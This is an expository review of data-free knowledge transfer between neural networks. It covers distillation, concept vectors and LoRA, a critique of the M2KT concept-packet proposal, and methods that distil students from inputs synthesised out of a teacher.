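# Knowledge transfer between neural networks without data: shared concepts, distillation and self-improving groups of models

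## How one network teaches another, and what "data-free" means

Knowledge transfer between neural networks means using one trained network, the teacher, to improve another, the student. In the standard method, engineers run inputs through the teacher, record its answers and train the student to give similar ones. A smaller line of research tries to transfer knowledge more directly, through internal representations of concepts, such as "France" or "addition", that the two networks may share. Researchers often call such methods "data-free", a term with at least four meanings.

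### Weights, hidden states and concepts

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of many simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to reduce errors in the output. Programmers do not decide what each layer detects. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, the first layers of an image network might detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into more complex patterns such as faces.

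While the network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, the hidden state. Most current language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a separate hidden state for each token. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, write the step from one layer to the next as

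$$H^{k+1} = H^k + f^{k+1}(H^k),$$

where $H^k$ holds the hidden states after layer $k$. Each layer computes a change and adds it to the numbers that came in. Weights persist after training, whereas hidden states exist only while the network works on a particular input. Their length also depends on the model. The teacher in that study had hidden states of 2,560 numbers and its two students had 640 and 1,152, so nobody could have copied a hidden state straight from one to the other.

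A concept vector is a direction in these hidden states that stands for a concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made such vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the hidden states over those stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and then removed the directions in which hidden states vary most on emotionally neutral text. At a given layer, this gave one list of numbers for "calm", another for "desperate", and so on.

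Steering means adding a vector of this kind to the hidden states of a running model to change its output. The Anthropic team asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into a chess-style rating for each activity. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The vectors therefore help to cause the behaviour. However, the model already had these concepts before anyone extracted them.

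The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as directions. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) defends only a modest version of it, in which the structure is approximately linear and stable enough for steering to work in practice. The paper also notes that if researchers compare two networks using very flexible, non-linear functions, some claims that the representations match become empty, because a flexible enough function can make almost anything match.

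Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights. It is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples. Since large models have billions of weights, engineers often train a small addition instead and leave the original weights alone. The best-known technique is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. For a table of weights $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, they train two thin tables, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, and use

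$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

The rank $r$ can be very small. A square table with sides of 12,288, a size found in the language model GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, but at rank 4 the two thin tables together have 98,304. Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The smaller file, called the LoRA adapter, works only with the original model. Subtracting $BA$ restores that model.

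*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) found that adapters did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. In training by trial and reward, even adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, matched it. The paper's suggested explanation is that each attempt at a problem yields roughly one bit of information, so a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each had at most 320,000 bits to store, while the smallest adapter for that model had 3 million parameters.

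### Knowledge distillation, step by step

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the standard method its name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They argued that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its particular weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could move into a network of a different shape. They preferred to think of it as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A small network can then learn the mapping of a large one without resembling it inside. (Dataset distillation, despite the name, compresses a training set into a few synthetic examples.)

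The procedure starts with a transfer set, a collection of inputs that may come from the teacher's own training data or from elsewhere, and that needs no labels. For each input the teacher's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible answer. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and higher values spread the probability more evenly over the answers. The full set of probabilities is the soft label for that input.

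Suppose that the input is a photograph of a car and that the teacher's logits are 4 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 0 for "carrot". An ordinary label and the soft labels at two temperatures then look like this (rounding makes the soft labels add up to slightly more than 1):

| Training target | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
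| Soft label, temperature 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The student receives the same input and computes its own probabilities $q_i$ at the same temperature. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Where correct answers are available, engineers usually mix this with the ordinary training loss:

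$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ is the loss on the correct answers, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between it and the soft-label loss. The factor $T^2$ offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which shrinks the training signal from the soft labels by about the same factor. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the correct answers than on the soft labels. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

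A soft label adds information about how the wrong answers compare. The ordinary label records that the picture shows a car, while the soft labels also indicate that a truck would have been a far more reasonable mistake than a carrot. Raising the temperature makes the wrong answers count for more in training, but it adds no information, since both rows come from the same three logits. Take a student with logits 4, 0 and 2, which correctly ranks the car first but wrongly ranks the carrot above the truck. On the ordinary label, this student has the same loss as a perfect copy of the teacher. Its divergence from the teacher is 0.20 at temperature 1 and, with the factor $T^2$ included, 0.97 at temperature 4.

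Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's soft labels at temperature 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The smaller network still classified most of the test 3s correctly, getting 133 of 1,010 wrong. Most of its errors came from a single number in its last layer that made it answer "3" too rarely. After the researchers adjusted that number by hand, using the test results to choose the new value, the network got 98.6% of the 3s right.

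This is an early sign that a student can learn a concept without seeing any examples of it. The student still learned indirectly from real data, through the teacher's probabilities on thousands of images of other digits, some of which look a little like a 3. When the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s, the student did much worse, with a 13.2% error rate even after a similar correction.

Language models are distilled in the same way, except that the possible answers are all the tokens in the vocabulary and the teacher makes a prediction at every position in the text. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) uses the divergence averaged over those positions as the loss. It also distinguishes the teacher's full probabilities from the text the teacher generates, which is a poorer signal because it gives the chosen token at each position but not the probabilities of the alternatives.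 Engineers can train a student on either, and many descriptions of "distillation" do not specify which is used.

A student can also learn to match the teacher's hidden states. Guigon and colleagues tested this with a teacher of 3.4 billion weights and students of 123 million and 735 million, using a small trained function to bridge the difference in length between the teacher's and students' hidden states. Matching the middle layer and the outputs together worked about as well as ordinary distillation. Matching the middle layer first and the outputs afterwards made the students slightly better at predicting text but gave no consistent gain on other tests. The study used only one teacher and one of its layers, so it is not conclusive, but it gives no reason to assume that hidden states automatically teach more than outputs do. The method still needed data, since every hidden state was computed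 from a passage of text and the training runs used up to 168 billion tokens.

### Four meanings of "data-free"

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer*, a survey of the field, apply the term to methods that do without the teacher's original training data. This covers methods that generate artificial inputs from the teacher. It also covers methods that adapt a trained model to a new setting with real, unlabelled data from that setting, which many readers would not expect under such a name. Sorte (2025), in *Model-to-Model Knowledge Transmission (M2KT)*, sets a different condition in a proposal to send concepts directly: no training examples and no teacher logits during the transfer. Four senses need to be kept apart:

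- no original training data: the student's training does not touch the examples that trained the teacher;
- no real data: it uses no photographs, documents or recordings from any source, though it may use artificial ones;
- no examples of any kind, real or artificial;
- no teacher outputs: the student does not train on the teacher's answers, whether probabilities or finished text.

Each of the first three is stricter than the one before. The fourth is separate, because a method could run thousands of real photographs through the teacher and take only the hidden states.

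For example, a hospital trains a network to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays and then locks the scans away. A clinic receives only the network. Its engineer generates artificial images, records the network's probabilities for each one and trains a smaller student on these images and probabilities. The method is data-free in the first two senses because it uses no real scans, from the hospital or anywhere else. It is not data-free in the other two, because the student trains on a large set of images, each with a soft label from the teacher. If the engineer had used the clinic's own X-rays instead, the method would have been data-free only in the first sense.

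Which sense matters depends on why someone wants to avoid data. The hospital cares about the first sense, but even that doesn't guarantee privacy, because images generated from a network can resemble its training images. The third and fourth senses are relevant to whether concepts alone can transfer knowledge.

The word "data-free" on its own therefore says little about a method. It is more useful to ask:

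- Does it use the teacher's original training data?
- Does it use other real data, with or without labels?
- Does it use synthetic inputs, and what produced them?
- Does it use the teacher's outputs, and are these full probabilities or only final answers?
- Does it use the teacher's weights or hidden states, which requires access to the inside of the model?
- Does it use calibration data, meaning examples that serve only to fit a link between the two networks, such as a function that converts one network's hidden states into the other's coordinates?

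Whether a transfer is data-free depends on the preparation as well as the transfer itself. A vector for "calm" is a short list of numbers that can be sent to another model without any text, but making it took 1,200 stories. What the receiving network could do beforehand also matters. A vector that brings out an ability the network already had is a useful control, but it hasn't taught the network anything.

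Can a teacher network use shared concepts alone to pass on knowledge that the student lacks? If so, what would follow for groups of AI models that repeatedly train, correct or extend one another?

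## The proposal to send concepts instead of examples

In November 2025 Sorte proposed Model-to-Model Knowledge Transmission (M2KT), in which a teacher model sends a student model a file of concepts. The student uses the file without seeing the examples that distillation would need. Sorte presents M2KT as a basis for "self-improving model ecosystems", in which models teach one another. The paper is mostly definitions and procedures, and its only evidence is one small pilot experiment.

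### The packet, the alignment layer and the loss

Sorte pictures each concept as a region in the space of a network's hidden states, called a "concept manifold". Two networks that can both add numbers would each have a region for addition, but in different coordinates. An engineer who could convert between the coordinates could pass the teacher's concepts directly to the student.

The file that the teacher sends is a knowledge packet. It contains:

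- concept embeddings, which are much like concept vectors;
- attention maps, which record how strongly a transformer drew on each earlier token while processing a later one;
- reasoning traces, the intermediate steps between a question and the teacher's answer;
- metadata about where the packet came from;
- a digital signature, which lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the packet.

Sorte also includes abstraction graphs, which show how concepts relate to each other (multiplication builds on addition, for instance).

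The student gets a new component, the concept alignment layer, to do the conversion. This is an alignment map: a function $\phi_\theta$, with adjustable numbers $\theta$, that takes a vector in the teacher's coordinates and returns one in the student's. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce a loss with four parts. The geometric part measures how far each converted teacher concept lies from the student's own vector for the same concept. If $t_i$ is the teacher's vector for concept $i$ and $s_i$ is the student's, a simplified version is

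$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}(\theta) = \sum_i \lVert \phi_\theta(t_i) - s_i \rVert^2.$$

The structural part concerns the relations between concepts, and the reasoning part concerns the steps that lead to an answer. The last part penalises breaches of explicit safety constraints.

The teacher's algorithm finds the concepts by probing and clustering. Probing usually means training a simple classifier on hidden states to detect whether a concept is present, while clustering groups similar hidden states. The algorithm then collects the attention maps and reasoning traces, assembles the packet and signs it. The student's algorithm converts the concepts, adjusts the alignment layer to lower the loss and runs a set of test items. If the results are good enough, the student keeps the update, though it may still have faults that the items don't test for. Otherwise it rolls back to its earlier state,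 which is easy because only the alignment layer has changed.

### The pilot experiment

The teacher was a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on symbolic arithmetic and logical reasoning. The student was a transformer with 120 million parameters. Sorte tested both models on arithmetic expressions and simple logical inference. Some tests were zero-shot, with only the question in the prompt, and others were few-shot, with a few worked examples before the question.

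For comparison, Sorte used ordinary distillation, with the teacher's soft labels for a large set of prompts. The M2KT student instead received about 1,000 concept embeddings for "distinct reasoning patterns", along with attention patterns and some reasoning traces. Sorte then used synthetic consistency probes, which are artificial test items generated from the concept embeddings, to train the alignment layer and a "small auxiliary head". This head is an extra output module that the general algorithm does not include.

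| | Distillation | M2KT |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 100 | 100 |
| Student's score | 91 | 87 |
| Teacher-generated examples or soft labels | about 150,000 | 0 |
| Concept embeddings | 0 | 1,000 |
| Computing cost | High | Very low |

If these numbers are right, a packet of 1,000 vectors helped the student almost as much as 150,000 teacher outputs. That would be a remarkable result, but the paper gives very little information for checking it. Sorte does not name the models or the benchmarks, and reports no repeated runs or error ranges. The teacher's score of 100 could mean that it answered every question correctly, or that Sorte rescaled the scores. If the teacher got 60% of the questions right, a relative score of 87 would mean that the student got 52%. Sorte lists the approximate number of computing operations as a measure, but reports it only as high or very low. The paper also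 does not report zero-shot results separately from few-shot results, where the student saw worked examples.

The reliability of the four-point gap also depends on the number of test questions. If the scores are plain accuracies, the standard error on the gap would be about 4.4 points with 100 questions, so the two methods could easily be equally good. With 1,000 questions, it would be about 1.4 points, and distillation would probably be better.

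A bigger problem is that the paper gives no score for the student before the transfer. If the student already scored 85, the packet added almost nothing. The paper also has no ablations, which are runs that leave out one component at a time to see which of them matter.

The figures for data use are also inconsistent. In the abstract, Sorte reports a reduction in data of over 98%, but using no teacher examples would be a reduction of 100%. Counting each concept embedding as one example would give 99.3%. None of these figures includes the inputs run through the teacher to find the concepts.

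### Why the loss can reach zero without any learning

The geometric loss compares each converted teacher concept with the student's own vector for that concept, so the student must already have one. Suppose the student can't add. An engineer could still run some sums through it, average the hidden states and label the resulting vector "addition". Training would then adjust the alignment map until the teacher's converted vector matched this one, without changing the student.

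A small example shows this. Take two networks with hidden states of two numbers each. The teacher's vector for "sum" is (1, 0) and its vector for "product" is (0, 1). The student's vectors are (0, 1) for "sum" and (−1, 0) for "product". The alignment map starts out by leaving vectors unchanged, which gives a geometric loss of 4. Training finds the map

$$\phi(x, y) = (-y,\; x),$$

a quarter turn that carries both teacher vectors exactly onto the student's. The loss is now zero.

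The student now gets the question "2 + 3 =". It tends to confuse adding with multiplying, and its hidden state is (−2, 1), which points more towards "product" than "sum". Its output layer uses the second number as the logit for "5" and the negative of the first as the logit for "6".

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric loss | 4 | 0 |
| Student's hidden state | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
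| Logit for "5" | 1 | 1 |
| Logit for "6" | 2 | 2 |
| Student's answer | 6 | 6 |

The answer remains wrong, whatever numbers the example uses, because its computation does not involve $\phi$. The student's answer to a question $x$ is $f(x; w)$, where $w$ stands for its weights. Sorte's algorithm changes $\theta$ but not $w$, and the stated forward computation, the steps from question to answer, does not use the alignment layer. Training therefore leaves $f(x; w)$ unchanged whatever the loss, so the other three parts of the loss do not help. Even if the reasoning part detected that the student was multiplying when it should add, the algorithm could not correct the answer, because it does not adjust any weights that affect it.

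A loss of zero is weak evidence that the two networks share concepts. Many models with around 7 billion parameters have hidden states of about 4,000 numbers. One thousand vectors of that length are normally linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so some linear map will send them exactly to any 1,000 targets, including random ones. To find out whether the map reflects a real correspondence between the networks, an experimenter would have to test it on concepts that were not used to fit it.

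A student network can learn by matching a teacher's hidden states when its own weights change. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) trained the early layers of a student to predict a hidden layer of the teacher, using a small function to convert between their different sizes. They then trained the whole student by ordinary distillation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a student with about 2.5 million parameters classified 91.61% of the test images correctly, compared with 90.18% for its teacher, which had about 9 million. A similar network reached only 88.2% when the correct class labels guided its hidden layers instead. The teacher's hidden states therefore seem to have been useful training targets. But the training used the dataset's real images and changed the whole student.

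Even then, it can be hard to tell how much of the match comes from the student. Swift and Psounis (2026) point out in *RAPID* that when engineers train a student and a conversion function together, either one can lower the loss, so part of the match may end up in the conversion function, which engineers throw away after training. They call this dilution, and to prevent it they used a fixed random conversion, so that only the student could adapt. They trained students on 40 million tokens of reasoning data, ran each setting three times and tested the students on four benchmarks. When they matched only the main hidden states, the average scores for fixed and trained conversions differed by at most 0.15 percentage points. Dilution thus did little visible harm, although several of the scores were close to what guessing would give, which would make a difference hard to detect. M2KT's general algorithm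 is the extreme case of dilution, because it trains only the conversion function.

### The auxiliary head and the synthetic probes

The pilot also trained one other component, the auxiliary head. If the alignment layer had no effect on the answers, any improvement must have come from this head. Sorte does not explain how the head connects to the rest of the student. Most likely it produces answers from the student's hidden states. If so, training it is ordinary supervised learning on top of a frozen network, and the teacher's concepts may be unnecessary.

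Training only a network's output layer can work very well on some simple symbolic problems and fail on others. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the output layer of transformers whose other weights were random. These networks reached 92.3% accuracy at judging whether a string of parentheses was balanced, but only 27.3% at adding ten-digit numbers. On a third task, addition that wraps around at 199, they fitted 47.9% of the training examples but got only 0.4% of new ones right, so they had memorised sums without learning to add. When the researchers also trained the input layer, accuracy was 100% on all three tasks. Sorte's student may have had an advantage over these networks if its frozen layers had already been trained, but the paper does not make clear whether they had.

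The content of the synthetic probes matters even more. If they included questions such as "2 + 3 =" with the correct answers, the head was training on ordinary artificial examples, and a short program can produce any number of those without a teacher. Addition also doesn't require a large network. Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that added ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Their models had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Sorte's student was about 73,000 times larger than the smaller one.

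The probes may also have contained no answers and only checked whether the converted concepts were consistent with one another. In that case, it is hard to see how the head learned to answer arithmetic questions. And if the teacher turned concept vectors into written questions, those questions were teacher outputs.

Sorte reports that the M2KT student's attention patterns were more similar to the teacher's in regions relevant to the concepts. This is hard to reconcile with the procedure, because a transformer's attention patterns depend on its inner layers, and the pilot supposedly trained only the alignment layer and the head. Perhaps Sorte was comparing this student with the distilled one, whose attention patterns distillation could have moved further from the teacher's. Otherwise, either the alignment layer fed into the student's inner layers, or the training changed more than the paper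 describes.

An easy control would be to repeat the pilot with the same head and probes but random vectors in the packet. If the student still scored about 87, the teacher's concepts would not explain the result.

### How far the method is data-free

Sorte calls only the transfer itself data-free, and most of the data is used before that step. Probing and clustering both work on hidden states, so finding 1,000 concepts in the teacher requires prompts, and probing normally also requires labels for which prompts involve which concept. The geometric loss also needs the student's vector for each concept, so someone has to run prompts through the student as calibration data and pair up the results.

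Sorte does not report how many prompts the extraction used. At 150 prompts per concept, 1,000 concepts would take 150,000 prompts, which matches the number of teacher outputs in the distillation baseline. At the 1,200 texts per concept that Sofroniew and colleagues used, the total would be 1.2 million texts. Methods that need fewer prompts may well exist, and the teacher's owner could reuse one packet for many students, which would reduce the extraction work per student.

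The reasoning traces are a problem for the claim that the transfer uses no teacher outputs. They record the teacher's steps on particular problems, and in a language model those steps are normally text the model wrote. Training on such text is a common form of distillation. Sorte took the traces from a "small curated set", so there may have been few, but the count of zero teacher-generated examples leaves them out.

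M2KT may meet the first of the four senses of "data-free", since the procedure does not require the teacher's original training data. Whether it meets the second depends on whether the prompts were real or artificial, which Sorte does not specify. It does not meet the third, because both the extraction and the probes use examples. It also does not meet the fourth if the student trains on written reasoning traces.

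### The sufficient-statistic argument

Sorte also gives a theoretical reason to expect concepts to be enough, using the idea of a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about a particular question. For example, if someone flips a coin 100 times to find out whether it is biased, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, because the order of the flips adds nothing. Similarly, if a set of concept embeddings held everything in the training data that mattered for a task, a student could learn the task without the data.

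The reasoning holds if its condition does, but Sorte leaves the proof of that condition to future work. There is reason to doubt it for arithmetic. A vector for "addition" may be enough to signal that a problem calls for adding, but the network's weights perform the procedure itself, such as carrying a digit to the next column, and a single direction in the hidden states need not contain that procedure. Reasoning traces could contain it, since a worked sum shows every carry, but then the most informative part of the packet would be the part most like an ordinary training example.

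Sufficiency also means only that the information is present, and a student may be unable to use it. The number of heads does not help someone who has never learned to estimate a coin's bias from it. Likewise, a student needs a way to turn a concept vector into correct answers, which M2KT does not provide.

### The author's own limits and a more charitable reading

Sorte describes the experiments as preliminary and names three difficulties. Meaningful concepts are hard to identify reliably in a network's hidden states. An alignment map needs careful design and enough probes to work beyond the concepts used to fit it. Unwanted behaviour could also pass from teacher to student unnoticed, so Sorte wants verification and a record of where each packet came from. In raising these reasonable concerns, Sorte assumes that the converted concepts reach the part of the student that produces answers. Sorte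 also lists privacy and working across different architectures among the advantages of M2KT, but the pilot used a single pair of language models and did not test privacy.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the pilot, a reply to the paper or code for the method.

On the most charitable reading, Sorte meant the alignment layer to feed converted concepts into the student's hidden states and left this step out of the equations. The step would correct the student's answer in the two-dimensional example. The converted vector for "sum" is (0, 1), and adding twice this vector to the student's hidden state of (−2, 1) gives (−2, 3). The logit for the right answer, "5", rises to 3, while the logit for "6" stays at 2.

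Other researchers have built systems that include this step. *CKT-WAM* (2026), for example, compresses a teacher's internal states into a context and feeds it into a student that controls a robot. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one language model's answers by replacing its hidden state with one converted from another model. This recovered 18% of the facts that the receiving model stored but failed to recall.

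On this reading, M2KT is an incomplete design for something that can work, and the signature, the metadata and the rollback could be useful additions. However, the student in the example could already produce "5", and the added vector only made that answer the most likely one. The facts Cheng and colleagues recovered were also already in the receiving model's weights.

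## Distillation with inputs invented from the teacher

Sorte's pilot used artificial test items made from a teacher's concepts, but the paper does not explain what they contained. Since 2019 other researchers have trained students on artificial inputs made from a teacher and have published their procedures, losses and scores. The student has no access to the original training data. Instead, an engineer uses the teacher to construct new inputs and give them soft labels, then trains the student on them by ordinary distillation. Most of the experiments involve image classifiers, and the students usually start from random weights. This avoids a problem with M2KT, because a student that could not do the task beforehand must have learned something.

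### Working backwards from an output

In *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019) started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until the teacher, whose weights stayed fixed, gave an output they had chosen in advance. This reverses ordinary training, which adjusts the weights and keeps the inputs fixed.

The simplest choice would be 100% "car", but that would discard the information in a soft label about which mistakes are reasonable. The researchers found this information in the teacher's last layer, which has a separate list of weights $w_i$ for each class. Classes that look alike tend to have similar lists, so the similarity between classes $i$ and $j$ is

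$$C(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert w_j \rVert}.$$

For each class, they used these similarities to set up a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. A target drawn for "car" would usually give more probability to "truck" than to "frog". For each target $y$ they then searched for the image

$$\bar{x} = \arg\min_x \Big( -\sum_i y_i \log T_i(x) \Big),$$

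where $T_i(x)$ is the teacher's probability for class $i$. The finished images became the transfer set.

On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a student trained on 24,000 invented images reached 98.77% accuracy, compared with 99.25% for distillation on the 60,000 real ones. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small photographs, where the student reached 69.56%, compared with 80.08% for distillation on real images. Most of the invented images look nothing like photographs, because the loss depends only on the teacher's output.

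### Matching the teacher's stored statistics

A huge number of images can produce the same output from the teacher, and most of them are meaningless. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepInversion, which narrows the choice using information from inside the teacher.

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers. During training, such a layer rescales the signals in each channel (roughly, the responses of one feature detector) using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. It also stores running averages of both for later use. A trained network therefore contains a summary of how its training images affected each of these layers. DeepInversion looks for images that would have had similar effects, by minimising

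$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{x}) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\hat{x}, y) + R_{\text{prior}}(\hat{x}) + \alpha \sum_l \Big( \lVert \mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mu_l^{\text{BN}} \rVert + \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - (\sigma_l^{\text{BN}})^2 \rVert \Big).$$

The first term makes the teacher assign the images to the chosen classes $y$. The second penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The sum compares the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ at each layer $l$ with the stored values. For instance, if a channel averaged 0.4 on the real photographs but 2.0 on a batch of invented ones, minimising the loss changes the pixels to bring the batch's average closer to 0.4.

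Matching the stored statistics improved the student's accuracy the most. On CIFAR-10, where the teacher's accuracy was 95.42%, a student trained on images optimised only for their class reached 13.61%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Adding the pixel penalties raised this to 29.98%, and matching the statistics as well raised it to 91.43%. A further term, which favoured images on which the teacher's and student's predictions differed, raised it to 93.26%.

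The method also worked on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Yin and colleagues made 140,000 images, many of them recognisable as volcanoes, brown bears or cheeseburgers. After training on these images, a student with the same design as its teacher, but starting from random weights, reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 77.26%. At the reported speed, one graphics processor would take about a week to make the images.

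### Searching for disagreement

Another approach makes disagreement the main objective. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, trained a generator $G$, a separate network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The generator and the student $S$ have opposite losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\mathrm{KL}\big(T(G(z)) \,\|\, S(G(z))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_S = \mathrm{KL}\big(T(G(z)) \,\|\, S(G(z))\big).$$

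If the teacher gives an image 90% "dog" and 10% "cat", while the student gives 50% to each, the divergence is 0.37 and the image is useful for training. Once the student matches the teacher, the divergence falls to zero, and the generator can lower its loss only by producing something different. Each round consisted of one update to the generator and ten to the student, and training on CIFAR-10 took 80,000 rounds. The student's full loss also compared where in the image the two networks' inner layers responded most strongly. Leaving out this comparison lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

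A student with 0.2 million weights reached 83.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on the generator's inputs to match a teacher with 2.2 million weights, which scored 94.73%. The same student reached 81.25% by distillation on 2,000 real images and 91.04% by ordinary training on all 50,000. Across six pairs of teachers and students, distillation with the generator worked about as well as distillation on the 2,000 real images.

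The generator's images soon turned into fine patterns that mean little to people, yet the student learned from them to classify real photographs. Micaelli and Storkey cite research showing that patterns people find meaningless can contain much of what a classifier needs. They also altered real images step by step until the student changed its answer, and recorded the probability each network assigned to the new class. On CIFAR-10, the two probabilities differed by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.68 for a student distilled on real images. The student trained on invented images therefore matched the teacher more closely near the borders between classes, although its overall accuracy was lower than that of a student trained on the full dataset.

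### Why stored statistics fail for transformers

Most transformers lack DeepInversion's main source of information because they use layer normalisation, which computes a new mean and variance from each input and doesn't store them. They therefore have no values for $\mu_l^{\text{BN}}$ and $\sigma_l^{\text{BN}}$ in the loss, and an engineer could calculate substitutes only by running real images through the teacher. Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues had already objected in *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) that methods of this kind depend on the teacher's architecture.

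In *Beyond Statistical Priors*, He, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained the same small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, from two teachers, one using batch normalisation and the other layer normalisation. With the strongest earlier method, the student reached 66.54% accuracy from the first teacher but 11.74% from the second, although the second teacher was more accurate. The second teacher was a convolutional network, so the type of normalisation seems to matter more than whether the teacher is a transformer.

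To find out why the statistics help, the researchers matched them one block of layers at a time. For a transformer teacher, they computed equivalent values to test how useful this information would be. Matching only the deepest block worked almost as well as matching all of them, while the early blocks, which respond mostly to textures, contributed little. Images of the same class also had similar statistics in the deepest block. The useful statistics therefore seem to reflect what the images show, which is close to the idea of a shared concept.

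UniDFKD supplies this information differently. A language model, DeepSeek-V4, writes 200 captions for each class from the class name alone, and a text encoder turns the captions into vectors that guide an image generator. One loss trains the generator to produce images that the teacher assigns to the intended class. Another moves the evidence for that class towards the centre of the image, where objects in photographs tend to be. The student then learns to match both the teacher's probabilities and a map of which parts of the image support each class.

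With the layer-normalised teacher, this raised the student's accuracy from 11.74% to 68.36%, compared with 83.20% for ordinary training on real images. When both teacher and student were convolutional networks with layer normalisation, the student reached 83.40%, within 3 points of training on real images. UniDFKD performed best in 23 of 24 combinations of networks and datasets.

The captions bring in knowledge from outside the teacher. The text encoder comes from OpenCLIP, which was trained on real images paired with captions, so the method benefits indirectly from real images even though it uses none itself. This outside knowledge may not matter much on easy datasets. For one pair of transformers on CIFAR-10, removing the captions and the encoder lowered accuracy only from 93.91% to 92.69%. The same test on ImageNet-100 would be more informative because its classes are harder to tell apart.

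### Several teachers, and teachers behind a closed interface

An engineer can also combine several teachers without their training data. In *IDeaL*, Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus (2026) distilled four vision transformers into one student. They started with "dead leaves", images that a simple program makes by piling up random shapes. They then adjusted the pixels so that, in all four teachers, hidden states differed as much as possible between patches of the same image and between whole images. This requires no class labels or stored statistics. The student learned to reproduce the teachers' final feature vectors.

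The researchers compared these images with equal numbers of real ones. The scores are accuracies on ImageNet:

| Images used for distillation | Real photographs | Optimised dead leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| 10,000 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| 100,000 | 81.7% | 78.0% |
| 1 million | 83.2% | 78.2% |

The student learned more from a thousand invented images than from a thousand photographs, but adding invented images beyond 10,000 helped very little. Adjusting the pixels was still worthwhile, since a million unmodified "dead leaves" images gave only 66.9% accuracy. The student trained on a million optimised images also beat the weakest of its four teachers on three of the four kinds of test. Although the distillation used no real data, the researchers measured accuracy by training a simple classifier on top of the frozen student with real labelled images.

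All the methods so far need access to the teacher's weights, because they trace how a change in each pixel would affect the teacher's output. Someone who can reach a model only through an online service doesn't have this access. Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026), in *ZOPGA-KD*, instead estimate the effect by trial. If $J(x)$ is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the desired class, they nudge the image $x$ in eight random directions $u_i$ and compute

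$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{J(x + \sigma u_i) - J(x)}{\sigma}\, u_i, \qquad \sigma = 0.01.$$

Directions that raise the probability get a positive weight, and those that lower it get a negative one. The image moves a short way along $\hat{g}$, and the process repeats until the teacher's confidence reaches 99.9% or 2,000 steps have passed.

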